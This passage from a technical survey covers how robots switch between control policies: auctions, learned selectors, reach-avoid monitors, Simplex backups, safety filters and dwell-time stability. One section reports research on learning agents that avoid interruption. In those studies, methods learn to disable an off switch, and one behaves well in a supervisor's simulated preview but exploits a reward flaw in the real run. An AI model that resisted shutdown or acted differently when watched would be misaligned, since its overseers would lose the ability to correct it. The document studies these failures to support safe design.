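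An auction's result can also go against the majority. If three cats each gain 2 from a left turn and one gains 3 from a right turn, the robot turns right, although the total gain from turning left is 6. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this problem and suggest adding some form of voting.

Their objectives were all of the same kind, with rewards on the same scale, so their tests avoid the problem in the hospital example. They leave mixed objectives, including a rule that puts safety first, to future work. In *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017), the network learns to scale the values it compares across objectives. This might keep the choice of units from determining which objective wins, but the network can't learn how many minutes a hospital would give up to reduce risk by one point unless somebody supplies that information.

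### Whether one reward undoes the choice

The main objection to learned selectors is that they fix the trade-off that a set of policies was meant to leave open. In SpeedTuning, for example, engineers choose $\alpha$ before training. If the hospital trained a selector to minimise minutes plus ten times the percentage points of risk, one percentage point would always count as much as ten minutes, and a ward manager who thought it was worth thirty would need a new selector. The selector and its policies also amount to one large policy, so for a single fixed reward, one network could in principle achieve anything they achieve by switching.

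In practice, though, one network may not learn it, as happened when AMOR collapsed under the discriminator's reward. Retraining the selector is also faster than retraining everything. Alegre and colleagues report that their selector trained much faster than the policy beneath it, and changing $\alpha$ in SpeedTuning does not change the task policy. Engineers could also give the selector the weight the hospital places on risk as an input, so that the manager could change it at run time. None of the three recent designs does this for the selector's own reward, so the objection still applies to them as built.

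It is also harder to find out why a learned selector made a choice. A log of AMOR's weights shows what the selector chose, and a user can edit those weights. Some of the choices look sensible, such as higher tracking weights during two high punches, but others are puzzling, such as a rise in the velocity weight when the character stood still. When the researchers gave the discriminator 2 frames at a time instead of 30, the selector put more weight on velocity and less on the feet and lower body, and they found it difficult to draw conclusions from the difference. The auction is easier to follow, since anyone can see which policy is in control and therefore which objective the machine is pursuing. But a ward manager can't learn in advance from either record what will happen on a wet floor, as they can from row 1 of the hospital's table.

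A hospital can combine the two by letting written rules limit what the learned selector may choose:

| Context | Policies the selector may choose |
|---|---|
| Wet floor | Careful |
| Visiting time in a public corridor | Balanced, Careful |
| Staff corridor | Fast, Balanced, Careful |

A badly trained selector could then waste time, but it could not run Fast among visitors. SpeedTuning has a simple limit of this kind, because its selector can never exceed the highest speed on its list. The selector would still need a risk budget for the whole delivery. Engineers can add a separate check that takes control when it predicts failure.

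### What policies learn from being switched

A policy that continues to learn while something else can take over may come to favour states in which it keeps control. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the shutdowns were only meant to keep it dry.

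They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy, and they call a learning method safely interruptible if it still converges to the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions. Whether it does depends on how the method updates its ratings. Q-learning moves the rating of the last action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action $a'$ that the machine actually takes next:

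$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

If a supervisor forces a poor action in $s'$, Sarsa's update uses that action's low rating, which lowers its estimates for states where interruptions are common. Q-learning's update uses the highest-rated action available in $s'$, whatever the supervisor does. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show how to make Sarsa safely interruptible by updating with an action drawn from the machine's own policy instead of the forced one.

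Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the machine can earn 0.9 by staying or 1 by moving to the second, where it can earn 1 again unless a supervisor forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in the long run and staying is worth 1.8. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the visits to the second state, moving is worth less than 1.75. A machine that includes the interruptions in its estimates therefore stays in the first state, where it is never interrupted.

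The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks suitably. The machine must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so it cannot obey every interruption while it is learning. The probability that it obeys may approach 1 only gradually, for example as $1 - 1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. On that schedule, the machine would still ignore about 7% of the signals to interrupt it after a million steps, which is a lot for a safety switch. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be made safe in this way. AMOR and the auction both use PPO, which is such a method. SpeedTuning uses a descendant of Q-learning, but its input is camera images, which have far too many possible states to explore as fully as the proof requires.

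Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the result for Q-learning to any rule that changes an agent's actions, such as a limit on a selector's choices. The rule can depend on the agent's whole policy. They tested four methods on two small grid tasks. In one, the agent could disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In the other, it could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which made its later movements erratic.

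| Method | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the policy's own action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and favour those that receive the most reward. The two methods that left the switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky, because they ignored every change to their actions, harmful or not. A robot that switches policies would have the same problem if its policies ignored interruptions. Fast would keep entering crowded corridors where the selector always replaces it with Careful, and would never learn that another route is quicker.

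In a third test, a supervisor first ran the policy in simulation and stopped the real run if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that did the task properly in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real run. A selector that chooses policies by previewing them could be misled in the same way if the policies learned from its decisions.

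AMOR and SpeedTuning freeze their lower policies before the selector starts to learn, which prevents these effects in those policies. The auction lacks this protection because its policies learn their actions and bids together. A policy's expected return after its turn depends on which policy wins the next auction, so training can reward it for leaving the machine where the other policies would gain little from control. In the hospital, Time might learn to drive so far into the waiting room that turning back would be riskier than going on, so Safety would gain nothing by bidding.

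## Switching when failure is predicted

The selectors described so far choose a policy to suit the hospital's priorities. Engineers can add another that checks only whether the policy in charge is about to fail and, if so, hands control to a backup controller. The hospital could then run Fast in an ordinary corridor and rely on the backup when somebody steps out of a doorway. The switch must come early enough for the backup to prevent the failure, but switching earlier than necessary wastes time. Engineers can base the switch on an estimate learned from simulated runs or on a proof about what the backup can achieve.

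### A fast policy with a learned monitor

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-legged robot two policies. The agile policy runs towards a goal at up to 3.1 metres per second while steering round obstacles. The recovery policy follows commands for forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A third network, the reach-avoid network, estimates whether the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision if it stays in control. A fourth converts depth-camera images into distances to obstacles in 11 directions. The team trained all four in simulation and ran them on a Unitree Go1 without further training.

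The reach-avoid value $V(s)$ of a state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\big\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{\,l(s),\ V(s')\,\}\big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows when the agile policy acts in $s$. The failure term $\zeta(s)$ is 1 if the robot is in a collision and −1 if it is not. The goal term $l(s)$ is positive when the robot is more than half a metre from the goal, and zero or negative when it is closer. Taking the minimum of $l(s)$ and $V(s')$ means that the robot succeeds if it is at the goal now or will get there later. Taking the maximum with $\zeta(s)$ means that a collision on the way makes the value positive, whatever happens afterwards. The value is therefore zero or below exactly when the agile policy reaches the goal without hitting anything first.

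For a robot at distance $d$ from the goal, the team used $l = \tanh(\log(d/0.5))$. Suppose the robot passes through three positions and stops at the last:

| Distance to goal | Goal term | Value if the path is clear | Value if it collides at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 metre | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 metres | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The calculation runs from the bottom row up. On the clear path, the −0.6 at the goal passes back to the start. In the last column, the collision prevents this, so the starting position gets a positive value. A robot that never arrives also gets a positive value, because its goal term never falls to zero. The estimate can therefore be used to predict getting stuck as well as collisions.

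To train the network, He and colleagues recorded 200,000 simulated runs of the finished agile policy. They used a slightly altered equation, because repeated updates with the original might not settle on one answer:

$$V(s) = \gamma \max\big\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{l(s), V(s')\}\big\} + (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), \zeta(s)\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999999$, the second part hardly changes the values. Changing the failure term mattered more. A term that jumps from −1 to 1 gives the network no sign of an approaching collision, so the team revised the data for each recorded collision to make the term rise in steps over the last ten moments before impact. This reduced the share of test runs that ended in a collision from 14.7% to 5.7%.

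In theory the robot should switch when the value rises above zero. The team set the threshold at −0.05 so that the robot switches slightly early and small errors in the estimate do less harm. Results varied little across thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1, with collision rates between 4.3% and 5.8% and success rates between 75.8% and 79.1%.

### Finding a safe velocity and reaching it

When the estimate reaches the threshold, the program searches for a velocity command for the recovery policy:

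$$\min_{v_x,\, v_y,\, \omega}\ d_{\text{future}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{V}(v_x, v_y, \omega;\ \text{goal},\ \text{obstacles}) < -0.05$$

Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, $\omega$ is the turning rate, $\hat{V}$ is the network's estimate, and $d_{\text{future}}$ is the robot's distance from the goal after 0.05 seconds at that velocity. The program starts from the robot's current velocity and adjusts it in at most five steps to reduce the distance and satisfy the constraint.

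The constraint tests whether the agile policy would succeed from the robot's present position if the robot were moving at the proposed velocity. For example, a robot running towards a box might fail the test at 3 metres per second but pass at 1 metre per second if it were already turning. The recovery policy then brings the robot to the new velocity, and the agile policy takes over again once the estimate for the robot's actual state is below −0.05.

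This works only if the robot can change its velocity quickly. The agile policy starts its training runs almost at rest, but the recovery policy usually takes over while the robot is running. He and colleagues therefore started the recovery policy's training runs at forward speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second, with the body tilted by up to 30 degrees. The agile policy's top speed in simulation was about 4 metres per second, so this range covered every speed at which a switch was likely. They also let the robot's knees touch the ground during recovery training, which helps it brake, and rewarded a low standing posture from which the agile policy can resume.

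### Fewer collisions and more timeouts

The main test placed eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 metre rectangle, making it denser than most training scenes. The team trained each design three times and ran each resulting controller 10,000 times. One baseline used the agile policy alone, and the other was a single policy trained with a limit on collisions, the approach described in the section on building policies.

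| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile and recovery policies | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Single policy with a collision limit | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

Adding the recovery policy cut collisions by 16 percentage points but raised the success rate by less than 2, because timeouts, in which the robot runs out of time before reaching its goal, rose by 14. He et al. explain that densely packed obstacles can trap the robot in a spot from which every direct move looks worse. In a hospital, a timeout would leave the robot undamaged but stuck in a corridor with an undelivered blood sample.

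Engineers could also reduce collisions by training a slower agile policy. When the team halved the reward for speed, the agile policy alone averaged 2.04 metres per second and collided in 15.5% of runs. The original agile policy paired with a recovery policy was slightly faster and collided about a third as often, which is good evidence that switching did more than slow the robot down. But the slower agile policy alone reached the goal more often, in 83.2% of runs. When paired with a recovery policy, it succeeded in 85.8% of runs and collided in 2.9%, averaging 1.87 metres per second.

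On the real robot, the pair succeeded in nine or ten out of ten trials at each of three sites: a dim, narrow corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. Its one collision in the corridor happened because the camera network missed objects in the poor light. The robot also dodged people and a pushchair in demonstrations. However, the reach-avoid network was trained with stationary obstacles, and the team warns that anything moving faster than the recovery policy can may hit the robot. That policy was trained on commands of up to 1.5 metres per second, roughly a brisk walking pace. The design also does not handle stairs or gaps.

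### Later versions for changing floors and moving people

The agile policy's training varied the robot's weight by only 1.5 kilograms either way. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, who include three members of the original team, added a network that estimates the payload, the position of the centre of mass and the friction of the floor from the robot's last 50 observations. The agile policy and the reach-avoid network both use these estimates, so the robot switches earlier when it is heavily loaded. In simulations with widely varying physics, the new version collided in 1.1% of runs and the original in 14.8%. On a real Go1, a trial counted as a success if the robot went to its goal and back without a collision:

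| Test | With physics estimates | Original |
|---|---|---|
| No payload | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 5-kilogram payload | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Wet grass slope | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Slippery floor and dry carpet | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The original system had carried 12 kilograms in a demonstration, but these trials show that avoiding boxes while carrying a load is harder than just carrying it. The new version relies heavily on the estimates. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them with random numbers in simulation, every run ended in a collision. The new version was also trained and tested only with stationary obstacles.

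Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, designed a collision-risk monitor for a robot that moves among people in places such as hospital corridors. The robot tracks nearby people with a laser scanner and maps where each may be over the next four seconds, widening the predicted area where the tracking is uncertain. They froze the ordinary navigation policy and used 50,000 simulated runs of it to train a network that scores the risk of a collision within four seconds. When the score exceeds 0.634, the robot switches to a separate recovery policy.

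A score of 0.634 does not mean a 63.4% chance of collision, because training gave extra weight to the rarer class of outcome. Feng and colleagues say that the score is neither a calibrated probability nor a safety certificate. They chose the threshold using simulated runs kept back from training, where the monitor caught 90% of dangerous moments and raised a false alarm in 1.14% of safe ones. If 20 moments in every 1,000 were dangerous, the monitor would catch 18, miss 2 and raise about 11 false alarms. In simulation, adding the recovery policy reduced collisions more than the better map alone did. The team also ran the system on a TurtleBot3, but that robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so its monitor has far more time to react than one on a running Go1.

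### Why a learned estimate gives no guarantee

The reach-avoid equation is exact for the true value, but the robot has only an estimate from a network fitted to examples. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) uses such a network to protect a simulated hopping robot, with the switch set to achieve a 99% chance of success. It reports 6.4% more successes than without the switch under moderate disturbances and 7.9% more under stronger ones, but the success rate stayed below 99%. The paper attributes the shortfall to states that the fast policy visited in use but that were poorly represented in the training data.

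Switching can put the robot in states missing from the reach-avoid network's training data. The network was trained only on runs of the agile policy, but the recovery policy leaves the robot in postures and at speeds that the agile policy would not have reached alone. Zhong and colleagues found this problem in their physics estimator. Retraining it on runs that alternated between the two policies reduced collisions from 3.1% to 1.1%.

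One remedy, described in *SEVI* (2026), is for a robot learning in the real world to switch to a recovery policy when either the predicted risk of its next action or the uncertainty of that prediction exceeds its threshold. This should catch some unfamiliar states. But the uncertainty estimate is also learned, and engineers set both thresholds from recorded data, which may not resemble what the robot meets later.

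Even a perfect reach-avoid value predicts only whether the agile policy will fail, not whether the recovery policy can prevent the failure. Suppose a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 0.75 metres to stop. If someone steps out half a metre ahead, the monitor can correctly predict that Fast will hit them, but the switch will still come too late. Agile But Safe also uses the same network to trigger the switch and to search for a recovery velocity, and the recovery policy itself doesn't observe obstacles. If the network's output fails to account for a box, the robot may not switch to recovery, or it may switch and then follow a velocity that takes it into the box.

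### When to hand control back

Once the backup has dealt with the danger, the selector needs a rule for returning control. Agile But Safe uses the same threshold, −0.05, for switching in both directions, so a robot hovering around that value could switch back and forth. Feng and colleagues use hysteresis, starting recovery at a risk score of 0.634 and ending it only when the score falls to 0.317. *SEVI* returns control when the ordinary policy's proposed actions satisfy the limits on both risk and uncertainty. *RoboRecover* (2026) uses the simplest rule, a timer. In tests on robot arms, it gives a correction policy 30 steps and then returns control, whatever state the arm is in.

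Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, proposed testing the return in advance. Their recovery policy takes over when a walking robot enters a trigger set, for example by tilting more than 15 degrees or letting its body sink too low. A naive rule would return control as soon as the robot left this set, and the ordinary policy might immediately bring it back. Their rule uses a simplified model of the robot's motion to predict what the ordinary policy would do over the next $w$ steps. Control returns at time $t$ only if

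$$\hat{s}_{t+1},\ \hat{s}_{t+2},\ \ldots,\ \hat{s}_{t+w} \notin \mathcal{C}_{\text{tri}}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is a predicted state and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{tri}}$ is the trigger set. The team tested several values of $w$ on a simulated robot that was learning to walk with its feet close together:

| Steps predicted | Time ahead | Falls in training | Uses of recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
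| 0 | 0 seconds | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 | 0.08 seconds | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 | 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 | 0.24 seconds | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 | 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Predicting 20 steps ahead instead of none cut falls by 63% and nearly doubled the use of the recovery policy. Rewards varied so much between training runs that the decline towards the bottom of the table may be due to chance.

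On the real robot, Yang and colleagues saved computation by setting $w$ to 0 and replacing this prediction with a timer that ended each recovery after one second. The robot learned an energy-saving gait in 45 minutes and the narrow walk in 29 without falling, and fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. These results are encouraging for the recovery policy, but the evidence for the return rule comes from simulation. They also report that the recovery policy occasionally failed to save the robot.

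Yang and colleagues were still training the ordinary policy, and they subtracted a point of reward for every step on which the recovery policy acted. They wanted the ordinary policy to learn to avoid interruptions, because an interruption meant that the robot had nearly fallen, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted policies to learn as though nobody would interrupt them. For the energy-saving gait, the share of steps under the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero during training.

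### Proving that the backup can recover

The Simplex architecture bases the switch on the backup controller. An unverified controller, which may be a neural network, acts only while a verified backup can still recover the machine. A decision module enforces this many times a second:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The module predicts the state to which the action would lead.
3. If the backup can recover from that state, the module sends the action to the motors.
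4. If not, the backup takes over immediately. It can recover from the present state, because the previous check established that.

The module doesn't require information about how the unverified controller works or whether it is about to fail. If the machine starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are correct, the machine stays in a recoverable state.

The set of recoverable states is the backup's region of attraction. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, define a safe version of it:

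$$\mathcal{A} = \big\{\, s_0 :\ \text{for every } \lambda \in \Lambda,\ \ s(t) \in \mathcal{X}_S \text{ for all } t \geq 0 \ \text{ and }\ s(t) \to \mathcal{E} \,\big\}$$

Here $s(t)$ is the state reached after the backup has acted for time $t$, starting from $s_0$. The set $\mathcal{X}_S$ contains the states the engineers consider safe, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a smaller set around normal operation. The conditions $\lambda$, such as the grip of the floor, may take any value in $\Lambda$. A state belongs to the region only if, under all those conditions, the backup returns the machine to normal operation and keeps it within the safe states throughout.

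For a delivery robot whose backup simply brakes, the region contains the states where the nearest person is further away than the robot's stopping distance, so the robot can still recover. At speed $v$ with braking $a$, that distance is $v^2/(2a)$. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 0.75 metres to stop on a dry floor, where it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and 2.25 metres on a wet floor, where it brakes at 0.5.

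If the engineers want one region that holds on every floor, they must use 2.25 metres. On a dry floor, the robot would then brake for everyone 0.75 to 2.25 metres away, although it could have continued safely. Underestimating the region causes needless switches like these and wastes much of Fast's speed. An estimate that is too large is worse, because the robot would continue at full speed on a wet floor until it could no longer stop.

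Having the lowest risk of the hospital's three policies is not enough to qualify Careful as a Simplex backup. Its 0.5% chance of contact is an average over whole deliveries, so it does not show from which states Careful is certain to avoid a collision.

### Several backups and a region assembled at run time

Jäger and colleagues reduce needless switching by computing separate regions for different conditions and combining only those that apply. Their wheeled robot must stay within 1 metre of the path it follows along a pavement, and the conditions are the path's possible curvatures. Both backups use a standard steering rule that aims at a point further along the path. One drives at 1 metre per second and recovers from more states than the other, which drives at 1.5 metres per second.

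Most of the work happens before the robot moves. The researchers first find a small region around the path in which the backup always converges, whatever the curvature:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\, s :\ s^{\top} P s \leq c \,\}$$

The matrix $P$ and the number $c$ define an ellipse over the robot's distance from the path and its heading error. The program then divides the other states into cells. For each cell and each narrow range of curvatures, it calculates bounds on every route the robot could take under the backup. If all the routes stay within 1 metre of the path and enter the ellipse, the program adds the cell to the region for that range. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries the pieces, up to a set limit. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup.

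While driving, the robot estimates which curvatures lie ahead during the time a recovery could take, and uses the states that belong to the region for every one of them:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{now}} = \bigcap_{k \in \text{ranges ahead}} \mathcal{A}_k$$

A gentle bend involves few ranges, so this set is larger than one that must also allow for hairpins. The unverified controller may continue if either backup can recover from the predicted state. During recovery, the robot can switch from the slower backup to the faster one once it enters the faster one's region. The unverified controller regains control when $s^{\top} P s \leq \alpha c$, with $\alpha$ at or just below 1 to provide hysteresis. In tests, varying $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1 made no consistent difference.

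In tests of the system, an injected fault reversed the unverified controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both backups available, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when a backup took over, compared with 0.41 metres with only one of them and 0.39 metres with only the other. Having a second backup therefore let the unverified controller stray only 3 to 5 centimetres further on average before a backup took over.

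The real robot needed a much larger margin. In the simulated runs, the module looked one control period ahead, or 0.05 seconds. The table shows the greatest distance from the path on the real robot, over circular tracks of three different curvatures:

| Time predicted | Slower backup only | Faster backup only | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 metres | 9.46 metres | 10.82 metres |
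| 0.25 seconds | 1.69 metres | 2.31 metres | 1.96 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 metres | 0.94 metres | 1.11 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.57 metres | 0.68 metres | 0.58 metres |

Only the longest prediction kept the robot within 1 metre in every setting. With a half-second prediction, each backup met the limit when used alone, but using both broke it in 3 of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues trace these failures to moments when the robot switched directly to the faster backup. The proof assumes that the robot changes speed and direction exactly as commanded, without wheel slip, delays or limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead makes up for these omissions, but the researchers found by experiment how far ahead to predict, so the proof no longer guarantees the result. They propose adding the missing effects to the offline calculation.

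They also tested the robot on an urban track, controlled by a neural network that had learned by imitating a human driver, with the module predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the backups took over about once per run, for about a second at most. These figures exclude the start and end of the track, where breaks in the path caused extra switches. Over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks, the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control period. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and the researchers want a formal timing analysis to explain why.

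Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, prove how quickly a backup recovers as well as that it does. They surround the backup's intended path with a tube of states. If the switch happens at time $\tau$ inside the tube, the distance $D$ from the intended path shrinks at a known rate $\gamma$:

$$D(t) \leq e^{-\gamma (t-\tau)}\, D(\tau)$$

With a decay rate of 1 per second, at most 37% of the deviation remains after one second and at most 5% after three. The method needs an accurate model of the recovery mode but no model of the fast controller. This helps when the fast controller works at the limit of the tyres' grip, where models are least reliable. The team tested the method on a full-size racing car in the rain and reports that it repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive racing line. The theory covers only one switch into recovery, so engineers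 need another condition for returning control to the fast controller.

### Filtering actions and blending controllers

A selector can also protect a robot without replacing the policy in charge. A safety filter checks each action and, if necessary, changes it by the smallest amount that satisfies a condition such as

$$h(s') \geq (1-\alpha)\, h(s)$$

where $h$ measures the margin of safety. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a filter of this kind as a baseline for a four-legged robot, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and a margin equal to the robot's clearance from obstacles minus 2 centimetres. The robot may then use up at most 30% of its remaining margin in one step.

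A filter's great advantage is that the robot continues with its task. Fast could still drive towards the ward while the filter reduced its speed near a visitor. But the filter is only as good as $h$. Suppose the delivery robot receives 20 commands a second and $h$ is simply the distance to the nearest person. At 1.5 metres per second the robot covers 7.5 centimetres per step, so the filter does nothing until the person is 25 centimetres away, and the robot needs 75 to stop. Subtracting the stopping distance solves the problem:

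$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The filter now starts to slow the robot when the person is a metre away. Full braking leaves this $h$ unchanged, so the robot always has at least one permitted action.

Finding such a function is easy for a robot that brakes in a straight line, but Jäger and colleagues describe it as an open problem for complex machines with limited motors. Without a valid function, the filter may reach a state where no action satisfies the condition. The filter may also have to solve an optimisation problem in every control period, with no firm limit on how long that takes. Near the boundary of the safe set, small fluctuations can rapidly switch the correction on and off, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

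Blending avoids sudden corrections by mixing the commands of the two controllers:

$$u = (1-\sigma)\, u_{\text{fast}} + \sigma\, u_{\text{backup}}$$

The share $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches danger. The commands change gradually, but the mixture may be worse than either controller alone. If Fast steers left round a visitor and the backup steers right, an equal blend sends the robot straight at the visitor. Jäger and colleagues note that opposing commands can cancel out in this way, or hold the machine in a state that neither controller was designed to produce. A proof about the backup alone does not cover the mixture, and engineers who want a proof for every mixture may have to bring the backup in earlier than necessary. Gradually changing the weights of a preference-conditioned policy can avoid this problem, because training includes the intermediate weights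 and the network can learn to steer to one side.

Some filters also use a backup controller to define which states are safe, and correct the fast controller's commands to keep the robot in those states. Berrueta and colleagues object that the robot then follows neither its intended route nor the backup's, and loses some performance whenever the filter acts. In their simulations of a small drone flying past obstacles whose positions were uncertain, a single hard switch outperformed both this kind of filter and an ordinary filter.

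With a hard switch, one controller has full control at every moment, so a proof about the backup applies as soon as it takes over. The check can also be very quick if engineers have computed the region beforehand. However, the robot stops pursuing the fast controller's objective throughout the recovery, which lasted between two and three seconds on average in the idealised simulations by Jäger and colleagues. Motor commands can also jump at the switch.

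## Handovers, rapid switching and instability

Switching can cause a failure even when each policy works well alone and the switch happens early enough. A machine that switches back and forth too quickly can become unstable. A single switch can also fail if the next policy takes over in a state it cannot handle. A minimum time between switches can prevent the instability but does not help with a bad handover, which needs a separate remedy.

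### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Suppose a robot has a position error and a heading error, and two controllers that each multiply this pair of errors by a matrix at every step:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each controller halves the position error and the heading error at every step. Controller 1 also adds twice the heading error to the position error, and Controller 2 adds twice the position error to the heading error.

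Each controller is stable on its own. If the robot starts with a heading error of 1 and no position error, Controller 1 raises the position error to 2, holds it there for a step, and then lowers it to 1.5, 1.0, 0.63 and so on towards zero. Controller 2 behaves the same way with the two errors swapped.

If the controllers alternate at every step, the errors (position, heading) go from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). Controller 1 turns heading error into a larger position error, and Controller 2 turns that into a still larger heading error before it has had time to shrink. The growth over two steps is the largest eigenvalue of $A_2A_1$, which is about 4.5. Longer turns change the result:

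| Steps per turn | Errors multiplied by, after one turn each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

With four steps per turn, the errors still grow slightly. If every turn lasts at least five steps, the errors always shrink, even if the turns vary in length, because each turn cuts their combined size by at least 37%.

### How long a controller has to stay

The dwell-time theorem generalises this example. If every controller in a finite set is stable for a linear system, there is a dwell time long enough to keep the system stable whatever the order of the switches. To find one, suppose that under every controller the size of the error $x$ satisfies

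$$\|x_t\| \leq \kappa\, \rho^{t}\, \|x_0\|, \qquad \kappa \geq 1,\ \ 0 < \rho < 1$$

The constant $\kappa$ allows for temporary growth after a controller takes over, and $\rho$ is the factor by which the bound shrinks at each step. After $\tau$ steps, the error is at most $\kappa\rho^{\tau}$ times its starting size. If that factor is below 1, every turn reduces the error, which gives the condition

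$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) proves that this dwell time keeps the state bounded even with disturbances. With $\kappa = 5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the minimum dwell time is 15.3 steps, so each controller must stay active for at least 16 steps, or 0.32 seconds on a robot that receives 50 commands a second.

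The bound is sufficient but can be longer than necessary. Different pairs of constants can describe the same controllers and give different bounds. For the two matrices above, $\kappa = 8.06$ with $\rho = 0.6$ gives five steps, while $\kappa = 2.51$ with $\rho = 0.9$ gives nine.

Keeping each policy active slightly longer than the minimum dwell time also helps against disturbances. In the bound that Nakamura and colleagues prove, the effect of disturbances is multiplied by $\kappa/(1-\kappa\rho^{\tau}) + 1$. With $\kappa = 5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this factor is 69 for a dwell time of 16 steps and 14 for 20 steps. The four extra steps, which take 0.08 seconds, therefore cut the disturbance term in the bound to about a fifth.

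A fixed dwell time forbids even one quick pair of switches. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse relaxed it in 1999 by introducing the average dwell time. As Efimov, Panteley and Loría (2009), in *Robust output stabilization*, define it, the number of switches $N$ between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ must satisfy

$$N(t_1, t_2) \leq N_0 + \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\tau_a}$$

With an allowance $N_0$ of 3 and an average dwell time $\tau_a$ of one second, a robot may switch at most 13 times in any ten seconds, and a few of those switches may come close together.

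To work out how large $\tau_a$ must be, engineers can use Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a machine is from normal operation, rather as energy does, and it falls steadily while its controller acts. Suppose each controller $p$ has its own function $V_p$, which falls at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and no function is ever more than $\nu$ times another in the same state. A switch can then raise the measured distance by a factor of at most $\nu$, and the system is stable if

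$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma}$$

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, show that delays in sensing or deciding lower the effective value of $\gamma$, so a slower selector has to switch less often. They simulated a system with two stable modes, for which the formula requires 1.30 seconds between switches when there is no delay. The simulated system became stable at about 1.2 seconds, and the required time rose as they added delay.

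If one function works for all the controllers, $\nu$ is 1 and the required dwell time is zero. For linear controllers, this common Lyapunov function can take the form $x^{\top}Px$, where $P$ is a positive definite matrix and

$$A_i^{\top} P A_i \prec P \quad \text{for every } i$$

Under this condition, every controller reduces $x^{\top}Px$ at every step, so the order and speed of switching do not matter. No such $P$ exists for the two matrices in the example, because alternating between them makes the errors grow.

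### Choosing controllers without switching too fast

Nakamura and colleagues combine a dwell time with a selector that learns which controller costs least while the costs change unpredictably. Their algorithm has three parts:

1. **Hedge.** After each step, the program calculates what every controller would have cost so far if it had run alone from the start. It gives controller $i$, with total cost $C_i$, a probability proportional to $e^{-\eta C_i}$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly past costs count.
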